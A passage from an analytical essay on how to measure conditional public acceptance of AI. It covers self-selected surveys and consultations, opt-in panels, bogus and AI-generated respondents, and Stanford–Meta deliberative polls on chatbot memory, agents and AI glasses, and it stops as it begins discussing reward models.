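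*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports the same pattern in India, comparing two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 with official records. Both surveys overstated how many adults had had a first dose, and the one that typically had 25,000 respondents was further off than a designed survey that typically had 2,700.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it answered. To calculate it, Meng needed the election result and the Indian researchers needed vaccination records. There is no official record of what people think about AI, so the best available check is to ask the same questions of a sample that was not self-selected.

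### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops with public meetings and a questionnaire that anyone could fill in. More than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in the country. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, compared over 36,000 of these questionnaires with answers to equivalent questions from a representative sample.

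Opinion was much less settled in the sample than among the people who chose to answer. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% of the sample's 1,363 members opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The gap doesn't cleanly measure self-selection, because crops and food are different subjects. But "never" is a stronger position than "oppose", so one would expect fewer people to hold it, not more.

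On other points the two groups were closer. In the representative sample, 85% thought that too little was known about the long-term effects of GM food on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. But 56% thought GM crops could help people in developing countries. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) put the gap in opposition in its headline, but also quotes Nick Pidgeon as saying that the survey results "broadly mirror a number of the key conclusions" of the debate's steering board. The open questionnaires exaggerated how many people rejected GM crops outright, but the worries behind that rejection were widespread.

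The representative sample had faults too. Interviewers filled quotas for different kinds of people instead of drawing a probability sample, and they started after the formal debate had ended, when some opinions may have changed. The organisers also held ten separate small discussion groups. According to the Open University, these were meant to check whether the people who came to open meetings resembled the general population.

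An open survey is especially likely to undercount conditional accepters, because people with mixed feelings have less reason to answer. In the hospital example, 30% of people always accept the software, 30% never do and 40% want a doctor's check. If firm opponents in a large population with that mix were three times as likely as conditional accepters to answer, and firm supporters twice as likely, the survey would show 47% against, 32% in favour and 21% on condition. Conditional acceptance would appear to be the least common view instead of the most common, even if everyone answered honestly and the survey offered an "only if" answer.

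### The consultation on copyright and AI

From December 2024 to February 2025, the British government asked for views on how copyright law should treat the training of AI models. Of the four options it offered, it said it preferred an exception that would let developers copy works for training unless the owner opted out. The government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the results for responses sent through the consultation's online form. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds preferences from emails, for a total of 11,520 responses.

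| Option | Online responses | Online and email |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with an opt-out (preferred by the government) | 3% | 3% |
| Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | very few |

TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* said that "just 3% of the public agree" with the government, but the 3% was a share of the people who responded to a consultation. Most respondents shared the views of copyright owners and the creative industries. Most responses from the creative industries wanted licences in all cases, while most from the technology sector wanted one of the two exceptions. The overall percentages therefore mainly reflect how many people from each sector responded.

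Organised campaigns don't explain the imbalance, which also appeared among people who wrote their own answers. Over 3,000 responses, just under a third, used template answers that interested groups had circulated. Even if all of these had come through the online form and asked for licences in all cases, that option would still have had about 80% of the form's other responses.

How people responded made a bigger difference. The share wanting licences fell from 88% to 81% when the government added 1,410 emails, so only about three in ten of the senders can have chosen that option. A similar number must have preferred to leave the law alone. Senders' preferences may have been so different because emails often come from organisations with lawyers and a long submission to attach, although many senders stated no clear preference.

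In a YouGov survey of 2,221 adults for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 67% said that companies should pay for the content they use to train AI and 9% said they should not, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. Among people who took a side, 88% favoured payment, which happens to equal the share of online responses that asked for licences. But about a quarter of the public took no side, and people without a view rarely answer consultations.

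A second poll found the public friendlier to AI companies. *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, reports that supporters of letting AI learn from publicly available online content outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among people who use AI. Publishers paid for the first poll and technology companies for the second, and each result favoured its sponsor. Both results could be accurate, since a person may be happy for AI to learn from online content provided that the content's owners get paid.

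YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2026) asked 9,816 British adults that question, and no answer got more than 44%. The consultation offered different options, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the wider public was spread over several answers, whereas nearly nine in ten online respondents to the consultation had picked the same one.

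### Who counts as the public?

The government at least described who had responded, but with an open web survey even the population is unclear. In August 2017, Tegmark published *Superintelligence survey*, which gives answers from the first 14,866 people to take a survey accompanying his book *Life 3.0*. The survey asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and which of 12 futures they preferred. Tegmark wrote that "we need to include as many voices as possible" and invited readers to add theirs.

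The respondents were probably mostly people who had heard of the book or followed the Future of Life Institute. They could live anywhere, so the sample has no obvious population to represent, and Meng's formula can't be applied without a sampling fraction, f. The institute updated the results as more people answered, but more answers could only give a more precise picture of the kind of people the survey attracted. The institute's 2025 poll on superhuman AI was better in this respect, because it hired a firm to survey a sample meant to represent American adults.

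A sample can also be unrepresentative because the researcher chose it that way. G2's *Caution, Not Rejection, Defines AI Attitudes* (2026) concludes that "public attitudes toward AI are best understood as conditional acceptance", but its interviews do not directly support the idea that most people would accept AI on certain terms. G2, which runs a marketplace for business software, interviewed 92 business professionals whom it selected for their direct experience with AI in hiring and promotion decisions. People who want nothing to do with AI would rarely have qualified.

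A second problem is that G2 says 84% of respondents took a "cautious but practical" stance, but explains elsewhere that this headline figure covers only those who discussed the matter. Its table shows that 52% of all 92 respondents, or 48 people, took this stance. Another 9% were enthusiastic and 1% focused on harms, which leaves 38% with no recorded stance. An AI system sorted the transcripts into these categories, and G2 staff reviewed them. The page then advises software companies to sell consent tools, audit logs and human review. These interviews provide no evidence that conditional acceptance is common among the public, though it may well be.

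### What weighting can and can't fix in a panel

Opt-in panels fall between a probability sample and an open survey, because the pollster decides whom to invite to each survey and weights the answers afterwards. In Meng's formula, weighting by age, schooling and region removes only the part of ρ that those traits account for.

Suppose that 30% of adults in every age group and at every level of schooling are technology enthusiasts, and that 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of everyone else would accept a particular use of AI. Acceptance in the population is then 52%. If enthusiasts are more willing to take online surveys and make up 60% of the panel, the poll shows 64%. Weighting by age and schooling won't change that figure, since enthusiasts are equally overrepresented in every group. The pollster could correct it only by asking about enthusiasm and knowing how common it is among people who never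 join panels.

A 2023 Pew study by Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau, *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, checked three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels against 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. After weighting, the opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6. Among adults under 30, the average opt-in error was about 11 points. An error of 6 points wouldn't reverse a result like the 78% to 8% preference for guardrails over no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's poll, but it is larger than most of the differences between question wordings in the 2023 polls about a pause.

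Verian (2026) ran a British poll on AI using a panel that people can join only if they live at an address drawn from the Royal Mail's database. Verian describes this kind of panel as relatively expensive but usually better than one open to any adult, and acknowledges that a web-only poll over a few days is more limited than a full social survey. Even a panel that starts with randomly chosen addresses depends on who agrees to join and who answers that weekend, so its ρ is smaller than an open panel's but not zero.

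### Bogus answers and answers from AI

Meng's formula assumes that recorded answers are true, but some answers in opt-in surveys are false. Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Courtney Kennedy and colleagues, 2020), which covered over 60,000 interviews, found that 4% to 7% of respondents from opt-in sources were bogus, compared with 1% in panels recruited by address. The usual checks caught few of the bogus respondents, since 84% passed a trap question, which tests whether people are reading, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast.

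Bogus answers distort estimates of small groups most. If 7% of respondents say yes to everything, a proposal with 70% real support will get 72%, which hardly matters. A proposal with 5% real support will get nearly 12%, more than double its real support. Pollsters should therefore be careful with small shares, such as the 8% who preferred no regulation to guardrails, and with small subgroups. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), Pew describes an opt-in survey in which 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

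Bogus answers to online surveys used to come mostly from people clicking through for the money. AI can now answer for them, and more convincingly. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that kept to an invented person's age, schooling and politics throughout a questionnaire. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials, for about five cents per survey. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election.

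The election polls were nearly tied, so a small number of fake answers was enough to flip them. Reversing a 64% to 27% result among 1,000 people would take about 370, and someone would probably notice. Pushing a conditional answer from 45% to above half would take about 100. Westwood showed that such fraud is cheap and hard to catch, but did not show that it is common.

Real people also use AI to write their answers. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people on Prolific, the site that supplied participants for several studies of AI attitudes. About a third said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. This is a bigger problem for research on conditions than for yes-or-no polls. A participant who uses a chatbot to complete "Lawyer AI should not be developed if..." will easily get a sensible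 answer about bias or accountability, and the researcher will record it as the participant's own condition. If many participants do this, people's conditions will look more alike and more reasonable than they are.

Panels recruited by address offer some protection against fake respondents, because nobody can sign up large numbers of invented members, but a real member can still paste the questions into a chatbot.

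### What an open sample is good for

Open consultations can still be useful, since a random sample would have missed much of what the copyright consultation found. If a trade employs one adult in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 adults will include nobody from it. People who write songs or run small picture libraries know things about copyright that the average adult has never had reason to consider, and an open call lets them share that knowledge.

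Respondents asked what would happen to a jointly written work if one author opted out and the others didn't. The Creators' Rights Alliance, a group for writers, illustrators and others, said opting out would be impossible for people with large volumes of work. OpenAI worried that every new training run would need a fresh legal review to find newly reserved works. The government can check such objections on their merits, and their validity doesn't depend on how many people raised them.

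The written reasons also change how to read the percentages. Many of the 88% who chose "require licences in all cases" told the government that existing law already gave owners strong rights. They wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on, so that owners could enforce those rights. The options made this group look opposed to the 7% who chose to leave copyright law alone, but many in both groups wanted nearly the same law.

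Supporters of the government's option also had conditions, and many said a workable way to opt out had to exist before the exception began. A poll that recorded only which option people preferred would have missed these conditions, however good its sample.

Self-selected surveys may also be useful for measuring changes over time. *Big data, big problems* (2021) argues that Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, and that researchers should judge a dataset by its intended purpose. If supporters are always 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, a rise in true support from 50% to 60% will appear as a rise from 60% to 69%. The survey overstates support both times, but its estimate of the change is nearly right. That estimate becomes unreliable if a campaign or news story alters who takes part between surveys, which is quite likely for a subject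 as contested as AI.

Experiments give the most reliable findings from people who chose to answer. When participants are randomly assigned to different question wordings, or to different versions of an AI system, a difference in their responses is a real effect among those participants, though everyone else may not react the same way. In *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, Alexander Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix (2018) examined 27 pairs of studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on a national sample and on a convenience sample. The effects were mostly similar, largely because different kinds of people reacted in much the same way.

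That gives more reason to trust the British finding that accuracy and appeals changed people's choices more than human involvement did, even though it came from an opt-in panel. It is less reassuring where groups are known to differ. For visa decisions, people who preferred officials and people who preferred apps differed over human involvement. If the panel included too many people who preferred apps, the estimated average effect of human involvement would be too small.

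A self-selected sample can't show what share of the public accepts AI, rejects it or would accept it on conditions. The same limit applies when AI companies invite users to comment on a model's rules, and when some participants drop out of a deliberative poll. An open consultation can still supply conditions that pollsters hadn't thought of, and they can then survey a probability sample to estimate how many people share them.

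## What happens to conditional support when people deliberate?

Most of the answers described so far were first reactions. People gave them alone and within minutes, often on subjects they had never had reason to think about. In 1988 the political scientist James Fishkin proposed the deliberative poll as a way to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider a subject properly. A sample of people answer a survey, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. The first deliberative poll, held in Britain in 1994, was about crime. Since 2023, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run several on AI, most in partnership with technology companies.

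### How a deliberative poll works

The pollster starts with a baseline survey and asks respondents whether they would attend a discussion event. Some of those who say yes receive an invitation. The others who say yes form a control group, which answers the baseline and follow-up surveys but gets no material and does not attend the event.

Participants then receive a briefing that describes several proposals and gives arguments for and against each. An advisory committee checks it beforehand for accuracy and balance. At the event, people discuss the proposals in groups of about ten. In Stanford's AI polls they meet by video, and software manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk, steps in when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, but it doesn't have to agree on the proposals.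 Afterwards, participants individually answer the original questions again.

The control group is needed because opinions can change without any event, for example because of the news or because the first survey got people thinking. If P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average ratings before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the controls' ratings, then

effect of the event = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

If participants' support rises by 10 points and the control group's by 4, the pollster credits the event with 6 points. This assumes that without the event, participants would have changed as much as the control group did.

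### Chatbots that remember

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Stanford ran with Meta in October 2023. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how AI chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people served as controls. The participants met in 166 small groups, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

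Three of the proposals would let chatbots use people's past conversations to give them a better experience, and differed only in the conditions. One would allow this even if users didn't know, another if users knew, and the third if users knew and could also see and delete their history. The table gives the share in favour before and after the weekend.

| Country | Users don't know | Users know | Users know and can delete |
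|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41.6% → 30.2% | 78.0% → 77.6% | 77.4% → 83.4% |
| Germany | 33.7% → 24.7% | 77.0% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 81.4% |
| Spain | 44.9% → 37.9% | 73.1% → 84.4% | 74.6% → 87.8% |
| United States | 43.7% → 34.0% | 67.2% → 74.5% | 67.3% → 78.0% |

Before the weekend, American participants' support for using past conversations was 23.5 percentage points higher when users knew about it than when they didn't. After the weekend, the gap was 40.5 points. These gaps are the minimum shares of participants who favoured the practice only when users knew about it.

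Fewer people answered "don't know" in the second survey, which could have inflated the change. But the gap also grew among Americans who gave a rating, from 24.5 points to 41.5.

The right to delete also had a larger effect in the second survey. In the first, adding it changed American support by a tenth of a point, and support in the other countries by less than two points. In the second, it added 3.5 points in the United States, nearly 6 in Brazil and 7 in Germany. People seem to have treated any mention of a safeguard as good enough at first, and to have distinguished between safeguards only after discussing them.

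### How much of the change came from deliberating?

Chang and colleagues compare people who deliberated with the controls using average ratings from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). These are the American figures.

| Use of past conversations | Participants | Controls | Effect of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users don't know | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |
| Users know | 6.87 → 6.96 | 7.18 → 7.27 | 0.00 |
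| Users know and can delete | 6.98 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.50 | +0.51 |

The strongest evidence that deliberation changed opinions is the fall in support for using conversations without users' knowledge. Participants and controls began with almost the same level of support, and it fell much further among participants. But it also fell among controls, so the event can't explain the whole drop.

These results don't show that deliberation caused the 7-percentage-point rise in the share of Americans who favoured "users know". Participants' average rating for it barely rose, and the controls' average rose by the same amount. The gap between the average ratings for "users know" and "users don't know" grew by about 1.05 points among participants and 0.46 among controls, so more than two fifths of the participants' increase would probably have happened without the event.

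The result for the right to delete is statistically significant but odd. Participants started half a point below the controls and finished level with them, at 7.50. If deliberation caused the rise, it brought participants to the same average score as people who had not deliberated.

In the other countries, the event lowered support for using conversations without users' knowledge by 1.15 points in Brazil, 0.49 in Spain and 0.46 in Germany, though the German result could be chance. Support for using them if users are told, with no other safeguard, rose relative to the control group only in Spain. Support for using them if users are told and can delete their history rose in all four countries, though the increase in Germany was not statistically significant. The most consistent effect was lower support for use without any safeguard, followed by higher support for use with both safeguards.

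Chance can't explain the results as a whole. Chang and colleagues tested for changes on 36 proposals in each of four countries. Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about seven. The American results are weaker: four changes were significant, and chance would produce about two. The tests appear to treat participants as independent, although people who spend a weekend in the same group influence one another. If 5% of the variation in their answers came from differences between groups, 393 Americans in groups of nine or ten would be about as informative as 280 independent people. Some of the weaker results might not be significant after correcting for this.

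### Conditions that didn't win people over

Telling users about a practice did not always make it acceptable. One proposal would let all chatbots give responses that some people might find offensive, as long as users knew. After deliberation, American support rose from 44.5% to 50.7%, but German support barely changed, from 41.1% to 41.9%, and Brazilian support fell from 56.0% to 49.7%. Only the Brazilian change differed significantly from the change in the control group. A warning doesn't stop a response from offending people, but users who are told that their conversations are stored can at least decide what to type.

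Support for romantic use was lower still. After deliberating, 36.6% of Americans would let people use chatbots in any way they liked, "including romantic relationships", if users were informed, while 41.8% would let people use them in any way they desired within legal bounds, whether informed or not. In Brazil the figures were 37.7% and 63.7%. A romance with a chatbot is legal, so anyone who accepted the broader proposal should have accepted the narrower one, but at least 26% of Brazilians accepted only the broader one. The word "romantic" apparently brought to mind a use that "any way they desire" did not. People evidently still react to the wording of a question after a weekend of deliberation.

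Comparing other pairs of proposals is a further check on whether deliberation generally makes conditions more important. The table shows Americans' support for each proposal without and with the condition.

| Use and condition | Before | After | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, if users know | 43.7% and 67.2% | 34.0% and 74.5% | 17.0 points |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if users know | 23.4% and 47.1% | 18.7% and 51.7% | 9.3 points |
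| Use online activity, with permission | 46.6% and 67.7% | 43.4% and 70.6% | 6.1 points |
| Help with human relationships, if the other person knows | 26.3% and 51.1% | 25.9% and 52.1% | 1.4 points |

All four gaps grew, but the gap for past conversations clearly grew the most. For humanlike chatbots, the gap in average ratings grew by about 0.64 points among participants and 0.52 among controls, so the event probably contributed little to that growth. Reporting only the result for past conversations would overstate the effect of deliberation.

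### Agents, glasses and a state law

Later forums discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in Meta's 2024 forum were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks on their own if the agents' actions were not transparent to them. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed agents in the Industry-Wide Forum. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved, according to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*.

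Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports the same findings. Neither summary gives figures for this change, so "more open" could mean a shift from 20% to 30% or from 50% to 80%. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider agenda.

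Meta also sponsored a forum on AI glasses in November 2025, with 319 Americans and 261 Indians. The glasses have a camera and an AI assistant, and participants rated three ways of deciding what the glasses should capture. The American figures come from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), and the Indian figures come from a companion report by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

| What AI glasses should do | United States | India |
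|---|---|---|
| Always process the surroundings and decide alone what to capture | 18.2% → 16.0% | 52.5% → 39.4% |
| Work out what to capture, but ask the wearer first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 70.1% → 76.1% |
| Process and capture only under the wearer's control | 72.5% → 85.5% | 81.0% → 81.2% |

(The text of the Indian report gives 29.4% where its table gives 39.4%, but only the table's figure fits the 13-point fall it lists.)

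Among Americans, glasses that worked only on command had majority support from the start, but glasses that asked permission first never reached it. The apparent rise in support for asking first came from a drop in "don't know" answers, from 14.9% to 4.4%. Among Americans who gave a rating, support was 48.5% before deliberation and 48.1% after. In India, by contrast, the gap in support between glasses that decided alone and glasses that asked first grew from about 18 points to 37.

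The American report compares participants with controls only before the event, so it can't show how much of any change came from deliberating. Some of the fall in support for always-on glasses might have happened without deliberation, since the controls in 2023 also turned against chatbots using conversations without users' knowledge.

Participants also rated who should decide how people use AI glasses in public. After deliberation, 67.9% of Americans said that people should decide for themselves, based on social norms, and 64.5% opposed having no rules, so at least 32% held both views. In India, 74.1% wanted governments to decide and 71.4% wanted individuals to, so at least 45% supported both. As in the Future of Life Institute's survey, people could approve of each option without choosing between them. Deliberation doesn't solve this problem if the second survey repeats the same questions.

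Americans' views changed most about workplaces and schools, where support for letting the institution set the rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%. Participants had talked about cheating and data security, which head teachers and employers have reason and authority to deal with. In private settings, 83.5% thought people should decide for themselves. Participants therefore wanted different conditions for the same device, with the same camera, depending on where it was used.

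One AI deliberation took its agenda from a law instead of a product. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event on the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act, which concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. The event had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. Even if the participants were simple random samples, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 7 points nationally and 14 in Colorado, so an event of this size can detect only large differences between Coloradans and everyone else.

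### Who stays to deliberate?

Critics of deliberative polls point out that few people are willing to give up a weekend to discuss policy. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels for the 2023 forum, and about a third (5,476) were interested. Stanford invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part. Participants were 9% of those interviewed, but this somewhat understates willingness because Stanford kept some willing people as controls. If it had invited everyone who was interested and the same share had come, 13% of those interviewed would have taken part.

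Each chance to decline can add to the differences between people who take part and those who don't, the correlation that Meng's formula measures. An Indian deliberative poll also lost many people. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 1,068 people answered the baseline survey, 570 were in the participant and control groups, and 271 completed the final survey.

Chang and colleagues reply that their participants were "highly representative". They weighted the results by age, gender and education, and checked whether participants and controls had similar opinions at the start. The groups differed significantly on one proposal in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil, about as many as chance would produce, but in Germany they differed on 13 of 36 proposals.

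This check can't show how the interested third differed from everyone else, because the controls had also said they were interested in the event. About 60% of the American participants said before the event that they had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Pew had found that summer that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. American users were 20 to 30 points more favourable than non-users to letting people use chatbots in any way they like. The high share of users among participants could therefore have raised support by about 10 points, and weighting by age and schooling would correct only part of that. The Indian sample for the glasses forum was even less typical, as 45% were graduates and only 18% came from rural areas, in a country where few people have degrees and most live in villages.

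The direction of change is more reliable than the final percentages. Experiments often find similar effects in representative and unrepresentative samples, and support for using past conversations without users' knowledge fell in four quite different countries. This is decent evidence that discussion makes people stricter about this practice, but not that 34% of Americans would accept it if everyone had deliberated.

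### Who writes the briefing and the questions?

A briefing also frames the subject, at greater length and more persuasively than any survey question. In all 11 national samples from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 Meta forums, the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives was higher after the event than before. Among Americans in 2025, it rose 9 points, from 38.2% to 47.2%. A sceptic could reasonably say that events sponsored by an AI company make people view AI more favourably.

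Stanford defends its briefings by saying that independent experts vet them and that participants can challenge them by questioning a panel whose members disagree. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. The results are a better defence, because a briefing that simply promoted AI should have increased support for nearly everything. Instead, participants turned against chatbots that used conversations without users' knowledge and glasses that recorded on their own. They became more favourable towards AI in general but stricter about certain uses, as one would expect of people who had worked out their conditions for supporting it.

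Learning more could also give people good reasons to view AI more favourably. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled deliberative poll by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues on AI in public decisions about refugees, welfare and parole. Participants became more supportive as they learned more. A different, equally accurate briefing might have had the opposite effect, which Stanford could test by giving random groups briefings that stressed different arguments. The control group receives no briefing, so comparing it with participants can't separate the effect of the reading from that of the discussion.

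Participants also learned less than the phrase "informed public" suggests. In the American glasses forum, the share who could describe frontier AI correctly rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. People can judge whether they want to be recorded without knowing how a model learns, but without that knowledge they would find it harder to judge whether a technical safeguard would work.

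The choice of questions is harder to defend than the briefing. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, and Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the later forum as gathering feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering". Participants can argue about the answers to a company's questions, but their own questions go to the experts and aren't added to the second survey as proposals.

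In the glasses forum, many participants worried about people who might not want to be recorded, but none of the three proposals about capture required those people's consent. The winning proposal gave control to the wearer, which protects a bystander only if the wearer is considerate. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) summarised the Americans as consistently favouring "individual agency" in public and private, without mentioning that nearly two thirds opposed having no rules in public. Meta sells AI glasses, so it benefits from omitting the finding most likely to interest a regulator.

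Deliberation sometimes produces results that sponsors might not like. The 2023 agenda included a proposal that chatbots should favour standard responses that don't rely on user data, and 64.6% of American participants supported it after deliberating. Stanford published this result along with all the others. Publishing everything prevents a sponsor from hiding unwelcome results, but the sponsor could still keep a question off the agenda unless someone else controlled it.

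### Does discussion push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that deliberating groups tend to move to a more extreme version of the view they started with. In a group that already leans against AI, most of the arguments people hear will be against it, and those who want the others' approval will shift toward the group's view. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change in groups with others from their own town. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

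Fishkin replies that a deliberative poll is designed to avoid this. It mixes people with different views, gives them arguments from both sides and doesn't ask them for a group verdict. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn looked for the effect in small groups from 21 deliberative polls and found it neither regular nor strong.

The AI forums allow a rough check of Sunstein's theory that discussion exaggerates a group's initial lean. Before the 2023 event, average support for using past conversations without users' knowledge was just above the midpoint of 5 in Brazil, Spain and the United States. Under the theory, support should have risen a little, but it fell to between 4.0 and 4.4, so the theory can't easily explain the main result. It fits the glasses forum better, since Americans already opposed glasses that decided alone and favoured wearer control, and both views grew stronger.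 But good arguments would have produced the same pattern. National averages can also hide opposite movements in individual groups, so a proper test would compare support before and after discussion in each of the 166 groups from 2023.

### Do the changes last, and whom do they speak for?

The effects of a weekend of deliberation may fade once people go home. Fishkin and colleagues found that participants in a 2019 American deliberative poll still differed from the controls in political engagement and voting about a year later. But opinions on a chatbot's memory may not last as those effects did. The 2023 forum's second survey followed the event, so its results can't show what participants thought months later.

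How much fading matters depends on what the results are for. Fishkin wants to know what people would think under good conditions. Such results can still be useful after opinions fade back, just as a jury's verdict doesn't become worthless when the jurors forget the evidence. But a company that wants to know what its users will put up with next year needs their everyday opinions. If those return to where they were before deliberation, the survey taken then may be the better guide.

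The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A deliberative poll's claim to authority rests on its participants resembling the public, but once they have deliberated, their opinions no longer resemble the public's. Among American participants, the share who were happy for chatbots to use people's conversations without telling them fell from 43.7% before the weekend to 34.0% after it. An American outside the poll who is still happy with this didn't hear the arguments that changed participants' minds. If a company follows the second figure because it reflects informed opinion, she has to defer to strangers whose reasons she doesn't know. Lafont argues that citizens who must defer blindly aren't governing themselves, however wise the strangers are.

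Fishkin answers that the result is a recommendation. The rest of the public can see where people like them ended up after thinking about a question, and they remain free to disagree. I think this is a good answer if the public can also see the reasons. In 2023 it mostly couldn't, because Chang and colleagues published the numbers first and left most of the arguments for later reports. Meta says it receives both the survey results and the main themes of the discussions, so a company can weigh reasons that most people affected by its decision have never heard.

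### Arguments without discussion

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a general trade-off in which small-group deliberation gains quality but loses representativeness and reach. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to keep some of that quality at a much lower cost by putting a briefing and opposing arguments into an ordinary online questionnaire.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* gives the full wording of a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. In about 20 minutes, respondents read what AI can do and what worries people about it, then considered a proposal that AI programs must pass tests before anyone can use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. They rated, in turn, how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against. Finally, they rated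 how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10 and said whether they favoured it.

Between 77% and 84% of people found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. The most successful objection was that testing would let federal officials build their own biases into AI. At least 53% found both this objection and the most successful supporting arguments convincing. Some of them may have been agreeing with whatever they read, but many probably saw merit on both sides, as Zaller's account of mixed considerations would predict. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents.

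The final choice had no middle option, but the rating from 0 to 10 shows how firm the support was. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5, a score the questionnaire labelled "just tolerable". At least 9% of the sample therefore favoured the proposal even though they rated it just tolerable or worse.

Unlike a deliberative poll, this method doesn't take up a weekend or let talkative participants sway others, and it shows every respondent the same arguments. But it doesn't solve the problem of unrepresentative samples, since the respondents came from several opt-in panels and the response rate was 7.9%. Respondents also couldn't ask questions or raise points that the researchers had missed. The briefing compared testing AI with testing new drugs before respondents had read any arguments, which may have raised support for the proposal. Because the survey didn't measure opinions beforehand or include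 a group that answered without the arguments, it can't show whether reading them changed anyone's mind.

The 79% also measures support for a rule, and some of these people might still refuse to let an AI program that had passed the tests decide on their loan. Stanford's paired proposals come closer to measuring conditional acceptance, because people judged the same use with and without a safeguard. A 20-minute survey could make the same comparison without a weekend of discussion. Showing the arguments to only a random half of the sample would help find out how much of the change Stanford observed comes just from reading the arguments.

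## Can conditional answers be turned into rules for AI models?

The Meta forums reported people's answers as percentages. Before a company can use those answers to train a chatbot, someone has to turn them into instructions or examples. Using public input to decide how an AI model should behave is called democratic-input alignment, and it usually takes five steps: organisers collect opinions, combine them, and write rules that reflect them, then a developer trains a model on the rules and tests whether it follows them.

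A conditional answer must keep its condition through all five steps. Someone who accepts a humanlike chatbot only if its users know it is a machine has A(i, x, c) = 1 when they know and 0 when they don't. A model that follows her view must behave differently in the two cases, and it can learn to do so only if somebody recorded the condition.

### How training loses a condition

Companies often train chatbots by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. A second AI model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices, usually with the formula

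P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

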